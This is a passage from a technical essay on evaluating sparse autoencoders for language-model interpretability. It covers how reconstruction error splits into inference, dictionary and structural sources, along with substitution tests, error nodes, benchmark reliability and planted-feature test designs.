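| 0.1 to 2 | 0.611 | 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0.529 |

More data reduces the uncertainty in the estimates without making them more accurate. The estimate from efforts between 2 and 6 is 17 standard deviations below the true value.

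Adding a discrepancy term makes the estimate less confident, but it still misses 0.65. More data does not make it more precise, because any constant fits perfectly with some discrepancy. If the constant were 0.5, δ(s) would be the true work minus 0.5s. Unlimited data would determine the true curve over the measured range, but not how to divide it between the simulator and the discrepancy.

Prior knowledge can resolve this. Friction hardly matters at very low effort and takes away more work as effort grows, so O'Hagan requires the discrepancy to start at zero and then decrease. The constant must then equal the slope of the true curve at zero effort.

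Varying the conditions also helps. Smyl recommends using several outputs or operating conditions, and *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) cites work by Arendt and colleagues in which modelling several outputs jointly made the constants easier to identify. In the machine example, a correct simulator would give the same constant for every range of effort, so the drop from 0.605 to 0.529 shows that the simulator is wrong, but not what the right constant is.

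Some ambiguity can remain even with unusually good information. In one test, *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) supplied the true discrepancy and tried to estimate only its typical size and how quickly it varied with the conditions. Quite different combinations of these two values fitted about equally well.

### Atoms that absorb dense structure

An ordinary SAE has no discrepancy term, so its atoms can absorb dense structure, just as the machine's constant absorbs friction. Suppose a feature lies along (1, 0) with strength 1, and a quantity present on every token lies along (0, 1). In prose text, this quantity is always 0.75 higher when the feature is present. If we subtract the value this quantity has without the feature, an activation containing the feature is (1, 0.75).

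An atom along (0.8, 0.6) with a weight of 1.25 exactly reconstructs the activation (1, 0.75). So does the correct atom, (1, 0), if a dense channel adds (0, 0.75). We cannot choose between these explanations by writing more about them.

Suppose the dense quantity is 0.75 lower when the feature is present in computer code. An SAE trained only on code would learn an atom along (0.8, −0.6). If the training data contain the feature equally often in prose and code, the best single atom is the correct one, and the dense quantity stays in the residual unless a channel captures it. But varied data may not be enough, because an SAE with room for two atoms can learn both tilted atoms and reconstruct everything with one active at a time.

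A dense channel can also absorb too much variation. Smyl makes this point about δ, which, if too flexible, absorbs variation that would otherwise help determine the constants. Engineers sometimes limit such trade-offs by estimating one part of a model first and holding it fixed. Delisle and Tan did something similar when they removed the first principal component before training their SAE.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the fit is divided. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which only need to make a model fit, from physical parameters, whose true values matter. With a discrepancy term, more data from efforts up to 4 improve predictions of the machine's work at an effort of 1.5, but not at an effort of 6, even though the estimate of the constant stays wrong. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise note that the method can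 predict reliably even when its estimates of the constants are unreasonable.

Interpretability researchers usually treat the atoms as physical parameters, meant to describe something real in the network, rather than as tuning parameters, chosen only to improve the fit. Tuning parameters are enough for a team that only needs a substitute for x on familiar text, so a good substitute is weaker evidence for the atoms than it may seem.

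### Replacing the activation

In a substitution test, researchers replace the activation at one layer with x̂, run the remaining layers as usual and measure how the output changes. Shi and colleagues distinguish what this test supports from the stronger claim that the features explain the network's computation.

One common score is loss recovered, which Google DeepMind used in its gradient pursuit test. Suppose a language model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and rises to 13 with the activation removed. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91 percent, even though a rise from 2 to 3 would make the model's predictions much worse.

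KL divergence compares the model's full next-token distributions before and after the substitution. It is the average of log(P/Q) over all tokens, weighted by P, where P and Q are a token's probabilities before and after the substitution. Prediction loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used KL divergence to compare the effects of SAE errors in GPT-2 small with those of random errors of the same length. SAE reconstructions of the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did. The gap remained when only one token was substituted, so it was not due only to errors adding up across tokens. Shrinkage did not explain the gap either.

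Random directions are a poor baseline for reconstruction error because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the later layers respond to only 77 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random error has about 10 percent of its squared length in those dimensions. For small errors, KL divergence is roughly proportional to that share of the squared length, so an equally long error with 90 percent there produces about nine times the KL divergence.

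*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated Gurnee's comparison with more realistic errors. It used the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. Neither vector in the pair was the activation being changed, unlike in Heimersheim's earlier baseline, which moved that activation towards another one. This partly subtracts the original activation, which does extra damage and makes the comparison unfair.

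With the new baselines, the effect of random errors came much closer to that of SAE errors. The two nearly matched at layer 6, but the results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues write that the gap disappears with such a baseline. This is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make, since they say the differences between layers still need explaining.

SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as a random mixture of real features of the same length. Missing features could cause this, but so could wrongly activated atoms or dense structure in directions where activations vary a lot. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise suggest that imperfect results could come from poor training, too few active atoms, a dense part of the signal or mistaken assumptions behind SAEs.

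The substitution score can also be good when the residual is large. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the network's output, so they can leave a large residual that hardly affects the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of these SAEs, KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50, or about 60 percent of the average distance between two activations, and then rose steeply. Yet the atoms of end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs.

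The score also depends on the rest of the network. Chen and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning the language model around an unchanged SAE, which improved the score.

### Error nodes

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, keep the residual in the analysis. A graph traces how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the output. Anthropic's graphs use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Error nodes add the difference between the actual and predicted outputs, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. The graph does not show what produced that difference, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches an error node.

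An error node resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term. Adding the right error vector makes any reconstruction match the activation exactly, however bad the reconstruction is, so the match is no evidence that the atoms are good. The share of the output that depends on error nodes is more informative. Engels and colleagues note that circuit analysis has relied on large error terms, which make the circuits harder to interpret.

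If a later part of the network reads an activation along a direction w, the atoms contribute w·Dz and the error node contributes w·r. The table applies this to the earlier example, x = (3, 4, 1), for one output that reads the first coordinate and another that reads the third. The last two columns give the error node's contribution and the total.

| Reconstruction | Squared residual | Output reading coordinate 1 | Output reading coordinate 3 |
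|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: 2 on axis 1 | 18 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Refit: 3 on axis 1 | 17 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Best code: 4 on axis 2 | 10 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| New atom: 5 on (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The third coordinate contributes only 1 to the encoder's total squared residual of 18, but one output depends on it completely. This dependence can be seen from the error node but not from the size of the residual.

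However, the error node can contribute more even when the residual is smaller. The best code has a squared residual of 10, compared with 17 for the refit, but it drops coordinate 1, so all of the output that depends on that coordinate moves into the error node.

The contributions also don't identify the source of the error. For the output that reads coordinate 1, the encoder's shortfall of 1 is weight error, and the shortfall of 3 with the best code is dictionary error. For the output that reads coordinate 3, the shortfall of 1 is structural, given the distribution of activations in the earlier example. A graph would show all three shortfalls as error nodes.

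One could combine the two kinds of information by weighting the residual before splitting it. For small residuals, the KL divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Replacing ‖r‖² with rᵀHr in the definitions of inference, dictionary and structural error would measure the part of each that affects the output. None of these could be negative, provided that the best codes and the best dictionary also minimise the weighted error. The approximation may fail for large residuals. The weighted split would also take much more computation than the ordinary one, because H differs between activations.

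Existing substitution tests usually give one number for the whole residual. Engels and colleagues tested its linear and nonlinear parts separately, but neither part corresponds to a single source of error.

### Whether benchmark scores track quality

Researchers also use proxy scores, such as probing accuracy, to compare SAEs, because the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE evaluations.

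Two of the scores involve deleting atoms. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the atoms most closely associated with the irrelevant concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the atoms that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that classifier's performance drops more than that of the others.

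Chanin measured each evaluation's noise by running it five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. To measure the evaluations' accuracy, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared their scores with how closely their atoms matched the true features. The table gives the smallest score difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. It also gives the rank correlation between the score and the closeness of the match, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 means the reverse.

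| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one atom | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, deleting 10 atoms | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, deleting 500 atoms | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, deleting 500 atoms | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Automatic explanations | 0.016 | not testable |

Automatic explanations need natural language, so synthetic data cannot test them.

Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP. Even with the standard 10 deletions, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 10 deletions had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the atoms. The correlation was stronger on features beyond those the SAEs were expected to learn, which suggests that TPP measures some kind of mixing between features. With 500 deletions, both scores fell over the course of training on Gemma 2 2B, as if training made the SAEs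 worse.

Probing did better, but it does not distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 atoms, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the average cosine between learned and true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable score was a version of probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. With one atom, the smallest difference it can reliably measure is 0.004.

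These thresholds affect how much we can trust earlier results. For example, BeFOND beat the best one-pass SAE by 1.5 percentage points in single-atom probing. That lead would be within the noise for one run of the 5-dataset version but well outside it for sae-probes.

Telling similar SAEs apart is even harder. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and recorded 34 measures during training. Only seven of these were enough to tell the variants apart with confidence, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. If each variant had been trained only once, the one that scored best could easily have done so by chance.

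Probing also detects bad atoms better than bad codes. In most of the synthetic tests, probing scores tracked the match between learned and true atoms more closely than they tracked whether the atoms were active at the right times. A probe can set its own threshold for each atom, so it can ignore many weak, mistaken activations. A solver that removed those activations might therefore improve the codes a great deal without raising the probing score much.

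The synthetic activations are exact sums of features along fixed directions, with no added noise or curved features, so Chanin's experiment could not test how such structural error affects the scores. Chanin also cautions that a score that passes these tests may still be incorrect for real language models.

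## An evaluation design that separates the sources

A team can learn much about where error comes from by replacing one component at a time and recording how far the residual falls. Separate studies have run most of the steps in the procedure below, but no single study has run all of them.

The team runs stronger solvers on the frozen dictionary, relearns the dictionary, and pairs each dictionary with each inference method. It then puts the reconstructions back into the network. The team also plants errors of known size to check whether the procedure assigns each one to the right source.

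### Fixing the comparison

The team first fixes n, k, the loss and the held-out data, because structural error depends on all of them. Every method must also follow the same rule about negative weights. If one principal component dominates the variance, the team needs a separate FVU for the remaining variance.

The same sparsity penalty can produce a different L0 at each dictionary width, and residuals at different L0 are not comparable. This could affect *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026), which trains a standard ReLU SAE at each width with the same hyperparameters and sparsity settings to attribute changes in unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) mainly to dictionary size. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a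 target L0. A team can tune a penalised solver in the same way, and should repeat the comparison at several values of k.

Changing the number of atoms, n, also changes the problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* studies dictionaries whose atoms have only a few nonzero entries. To give an ordinary dictionary the same number of learned values, the paper cuts it from 16,384 atoms to 240, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The comparison is fair on storage, but the two dictionaries have different structural errors.

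The data need three parts: one for training, one for choosing among solvers and dictionaries, and one for the final results. Each document should go entirely into one part, because tokens from the same document resemble each other.

### Stronger solvers on the same dictionary

The evaluation starts with the encoder's codes and refits their weights by least squares. It then runs gradient pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit, and a longer search that can also drop atoms it has already chosen. For each activation, it keeps the best code found so far, including the encoder's, so extra computation never raises the error.

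The drop in residual from the refit is weight error, and any further drop is a lower bound on support error. If the last two solvers give nearly the same residual, the team can reasonably stop, although both may be missing the same codes. On a small sample, the team can also try to prove that no code does much better.

This step is practical. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports speeds on one GPU of about 1.8 million tokens per second for the encoder and 13,000 for orthogonal matching pursuit. At that speed, matching pursuit takes about 20 seconds on a test set of 250,000 activations, but nearly 11 hours for a single pass over 500 million training activations.

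The team should also run the strongest solver on a random dictionary with the same n and L0, to control for gains that come from overlap alone.

### Relearning the dictionary

Next, the team trains new dictionaries with n atoms, using several algorithms and several seeds for each. At least one run should start from the existing dictionary and continue training it with a solver in place of the encoder. The team then uses the same solver to code the held-out activations with every dictionary.

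The lowest residual is an upper bound on E*, the error of the best possible dictionary. The average over seeds instead measures how well an algorithm usually does.

Training dictionaries at other widths helps in two ways. If a wider dictionary has higher error than a narrower one, training or inference has failed. The team can also use the n most useful atoms from a wider dictionary as another candidate at width n.

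*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of the true atoms, starting with the most common, so atoms learned at width n should reappear at width 2n. However, the paper allows that an extremely small vocabulary might include a combined word like "sidewalktree" to save space. Atoms that split into several when the dictionary grows may be such mixtures, even if they were the best choice for reconstruction at the smaller size.

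### Crossing dictionaries with inference methods

The team tests every dictionary with every inference method. Each dictionary needs its own encoder, trained with the dictionary's atoms held fixed, because an encoder trained for another dictionary produces scores for that dictionary's atoms.

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, ran a large version of this design on images. Sparse coding had been beating simpler methods at classification, and they wanted to know whether this was because it learned better dictionaries or computed better codes. They used nine methods to build dictionaries of 1,600 atoms from small colour patches, coded the images with several encoders, and trained a linear classifier on the results. The table gives some of their accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

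| Dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding solver | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 70.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random image patches | 76.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Matching pursuit with one active atom | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The soft threshold subtracts a constant from each atom's overlap with the patch and sets negative results to zero, much like a ReLU encoder.

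With their usual encoders, the sparse coding dictionary beats the one-atom dictionary by 6.5 points. When both use the sparse coding solver, the sparse coding dictionary is 0.2 points behind. Someone who compared only the complete methods could have attributed the encoder's advantage to the dictionary.

The soft threshold's success at classification doesn't show that it leaves a small reconstruction residual, though. Coates and Ng also chose the best settings separately for each combination, so sparsity was not matched.

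*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* includes a smaller crossed design on language model activations. The table shows the share of prediction loss recovered at layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, with k = 64.

| Dictionary | Encoder | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms with 30 nonzero entries each | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| 240 ordinary atoms | 0.767 | 0.772 |

The ordinary dictionary is 0.060 ahead with encoders but only 0.007 ahead with the solver, and the paper concludes that most of the gap is an encoder effect. But if we change the dictionary first, that change gains 0.060 and the solver then adds only 0.005. Either change alone recovers nearly all of the 0.065 that both recover together, so how much of the gain we attribute to each depends on the order in which we make them.

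The two dictionaries also differ in size and encoder type. The larger dictionary, with 16,384 atoms, must use its own transpose as the encoder, while the smaller one has an encoder with separately learned weights. This difference in encoders may partly explain why the larger dictionary gains so much more from a solver.

### Reporting the interaction

Two changes can also reinforce each other. Suppose a team measures these FVUs at the same n and k:

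| | Encoder | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Better dictionary | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Together, the two changes remove 0.18. How much of that belongs to each depends on the order:

| Order of replacement | Credited to inference | Credited to the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, then dictionary | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Dictionary, then inference | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Replacing the encoder with the solver helps twice as much on the better dictionary. This could happen if the better dictionary has more overlapping atoms, since an encoder tends to activate these together while a solver can distinguish them.

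The interaction is the difference between the solver's gains on the two dictionaries:

(0.20 − 0.12) − (0.30 − 0.26) = 0.04

A positive interaction means the two changes together remove more than the sum of what each removes alone. In the Llama example, the interaction for loss recovered is negative (0.005 − 0.058 = −0.053) because the two changes mostly fix the same loss.

The clearest report lists all the parts of the original 0.30:

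- 0.04 goes with a better solver alone.
- 0.10 goes with a better dictionary alone.
- Another 0.04 goes only when the team changes both.
- 0.12 remains.

Averaging over the two orders attributes 0.06 to inference and 0.12 to the dictionary. These averages are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain. They are convenient when each source needs a single figure, but they split the interaction equally by convention. The averages would be the same if the solver removed 0.06 and the dictionary 0.12 independently, so they should not replace the four FVUs.

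The definitions of inference and dictionary error used so far assume that the codes are improved first and then the dictionary, so they attribute 0.04 to inference here. A team that has to keep a fast encoder would care more about the 0.10 it can gain by changing only the dictionary.

### Testing the effect on the network

The team then substitutes the reconstructions from all four combinations into the unchanged network and measures the KL divergence of its predictions. This gives a second grid, with its own gains and interaction.

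The FVU and KL grids may disagree. If the solver lowers the FVU but not the KL divergence, it may have removed error in directions that have little effect on later layers, or it may have introduced new errors that affect those layers more. KL divergence is not a sum of squares, and neither the solver nor the new dictionary minimises it, so a "gain" in the KL grid can be negative, and the grid does not split the residual into inference, dictionary and structural error.

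### Planted tests

Engineers who write simulations test their programs with manufactured solutions. Suppose a program solves the equation

u″ + u³ = s

for a given source s. Instead of choosing s and trying to work out u, the engineer chooses u = sin x and puts it into the left-hand side, which gives s = sin³x − sin x. If the program receives this source and the matching boundary values, it should return sin x. The chosen solution need not be physically realistic, since the program has to solve the same equation either way.

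Engineers also check how fast the error shrinks. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, and a slower decrease suggests a mistake. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) applies such tests to a toolkit for simulating plasmas and calls them the most rigorous test of a numerical implementation.

Salari and Knupp write in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but their blind tests include mistakes it can't expose. The method can verify a program but can't validate its equations.

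A planted test applies the same idea to activations. The team adds components that it knows exactly to real activations. For instance, it could add 400 new features with directions that barely overlap, each present on 1 percent of tokens, so that four are present on average. If each has a squared length of 2.5 percent of the activations' variance, together they add about 10 percent to that variance. The team raises n by 400 and the average L0 by 4 to make room for them.

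The team can then create errors whose source it knows:

| Planted component | What the team supplies | Source the procedure should report |
|---|---|---|
| 400 sparse features | the old atoms plus 400 copies of old atoms | dictionary, about 0.10 |
| 400 sparse features | the old and planted atoms, with planted weights halved | inference, about 0.025 |
| Gaussian noise in every dimension | the best available dictionary and solver | mostly structural |

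The copies keep n equal without adding any new directions. If the procedure measures only 0.08 of dictionary error in that test, the solver has probably reconstructed part of the planted features from old atoms that overlap with them. The 0.02 shortfall shows how easily the method fails to detect a feature missing from the dictionary.

Relearning the dictionary on the planted data is even more useful. Suppose the best new dictionary removes only 0.07 of the 0.10 dictionary error. The remaining 0.03 is dictionary error that the procedure failed to find, and the team would otherwise mistake it for structural error. The team learns that its algorithms miss features of this strength and frequency, and it can repeat the test with weaker or rarer ones. It can also check that the missed part keeps shrinking as the algorithms get more data, which is the nearest equivalent to halving the grid spacing.

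With 768 dimensions, 32,768 atoms and k = 32, the covering argument showed that no dictionary can bring the FVU of pure Gaussian noise below 0.42. The same minimum applies if the team adds the noise to activations that are unrelated to it, because moving the centre of the noise can't put more of it near the span of any k atoms. If the noise variance is 0.20 times the original variance, the squared residual must be at least 0.084 in the same units. A lower residual would mean that some codes used too many atoms or that test data had leaked into training.

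A planted dense component that fills only 20 dimensions would test a different part of the procedure. A dense channel with 20 components should remove the planted component completely, even if the team uses 20 fewer active atoms to keep the total equal.

Real features are often not independent. For example, a "Labrador" feature should be active only when "dog" is. To imitate this, the team could plant a feature only on tokens where a particular existing atom is active, and see whether relearning merges the two. One person could also choose the mixture of planted errors and hide it from whoever runs the procedure.

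Planted tests involve less of an inverse crime than tests on fully synthetic data, because most of each activation is still real. But they can't test the effect on the network, because it never learned to use the planted directions. Passing these tests also doesn't prove that real features resemble the planted ones.

### Studies that come close

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) takes its true feature directions from the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 3 270M, keeping only atoms whose cosines with each other are below 0.2. It generates activations by summing these atoms and trains new SAEs on those activations. The directions are more realistic than random ones, but selecting nearly perpendicular atoms removes much of the overlap that causes inference error. Each atom activates independently of the others 20 percent of the time, so with 100 atoms, about 20 would be active at once.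 The activations contain only the chosen atoms, so this part of the study can't test for dense structure.

Engels and colleagues came closer because the simulation they used to check their regression started from an SAE's reconstructions and included noise. But they did not use the simulation to compare solvers or relearn the dictionary.

*SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, uses a synthetic test with two useful features. The test plants 512 concepts in three artificial models and adds noise, which limits how much variance any method can explain. It also includes a control without sharing that should fail, and recovery does collapse there.

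A procedure should also be tested on data for which it should report a large structural error. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) did this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, testing their sparsity measures on synthetic sparse data and several other kinds of data before applying them to language models. Sparse sums fitted the language model activations significantly better than they fitted the control datasets.

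### Sampling uncertainty

The interaction combines four FVUs, so it can be noisy even when each one looks precise. Suppose the FVU varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a team has five dictionaries of each type. If the team treats the four averages as independent, the 95 percent interval for the interaction of 0.04 runs from about 0.00 to 0.08.

But the encoder and the solver use the same dictionaries, so the team can first calculate the solver's gain for each dictionary. If those gains vary by only 0.005 for the learned dictionaries and 0.01 for the better ones, the interval narrows to between 0.03 and 0.05. The team should likewise use the same test documents for every combination.

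The choice of documents also adds uncertainty. Delisle and Tan checked one of their results on GPT-2 by resampling training seeds and evaluation articles together. Resampling individual tokens would make the figures look too precise because tokens from the same document are not independent, which is also why whole documents must stay on one side of a data split.

If the team has only one run per method, it can use the smallest reliable difference from Chanin's benchmark tests as a threshold, 3.93 times the standard deviation over five repeats. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives a threshold of about 0.04, as large as the solver's gain on the learned dictionary. But Chanin's repeats reran the evaluation on one trained SAE, so the threshold doesn't account for variation between training runs.

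Choosing the best of many dictionaries causes another bias, because the winner's score is partly due to luck on the data used to choose it. The final figures therefore need to be computed on separate data.

### What common designs can tell apart

The table compares the usual designs. "Bounds" means that a design gives a lower or upper limit, and "confounds" means that it can't separate the source from at least one other.

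| Design | Inference error | Dictionary error | Structural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder swap on a frozen dictionary | bounds from below | confounds with structural | confounds with dictionary |
| Width scaling with SAE encoders | confounds | confounds | bounds from above at each width |
| Residual regression | confounds | confounds | confounds |
| Seed comparison | confounds | bounds from below only if the codes are optimal | bounds from above |
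| Substitution into the network | confounds | confounds | confounds |
| Planting | isolates the planted part | isolates the planted part | bounds the planted part |
| Full crossed design | bounds from below | bounds only with a proof about the codes | bounds from above |

An encoder swap would isolate inference error if the solver were perfect. A seed comparison gives a lower bound on dictionary error. If two dictionaries of the same size both have their best codes, the one with the larger residual must have dictionary error at least as large as the difference between the two residuals. Comparing only the directions of their atoms gives no such bound.

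### The limit on attribution

For given n and k, the distribution of activations determines the structural error, but nobody can compute it because dictionary learning is NP-hard, as Korznikov and colleagues note. Any trained dictionary gives an upper bound. Principal component analysis gives a lower bound, because n atoms span at most n dimensions, but this bound is zero when there are at least as many atoms as dimensions, as in nearly all SAE dictionaries.

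In the invented example, the solver's 0.26 is an upper limit on the error of the learned dictionary with its best codes, and 0.12 is an upper limit on structural error. Dictionary error is the difference between the two true values, so it could be larger or smaller than the measured 0.14. Suppose the team can also prove that no codes for the learned dictionary bring the FVU below 0.22. The possible ranges are then:

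| Source | From the four FVUs | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.04 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Dictionary | 0 to 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Structural | 0 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 |

The three errors still have to add up to 0.30. If a new algorithm finds a dictionary with an FVU of 0.09, the upper limit on structural error falls from 0.12 to 0.09 and the lower limit on dictionary error rises by 0.03, although the network has not changed. The team should therefore report structural error as "at most 0.12" and list the algorithms it tried.

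Narrower ranges require an assumption. If the team assumes that a tenth of the variance is independent Gaussian noise, equally strong in all 768 dimensions, then structural error is at least 0.042 for 32,768 atoms and k = 32. If it assumes instead that every activation is an exact sum of at most k of n true atoms, structural error is zero, and dictionary error is between 0.22 and 0.26. The four measured FVUs are compatible with either assumption. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that the true dictionary is unavailable for real activations, so the team can't decide between the assumptions by comparing its atoms with the true ones.
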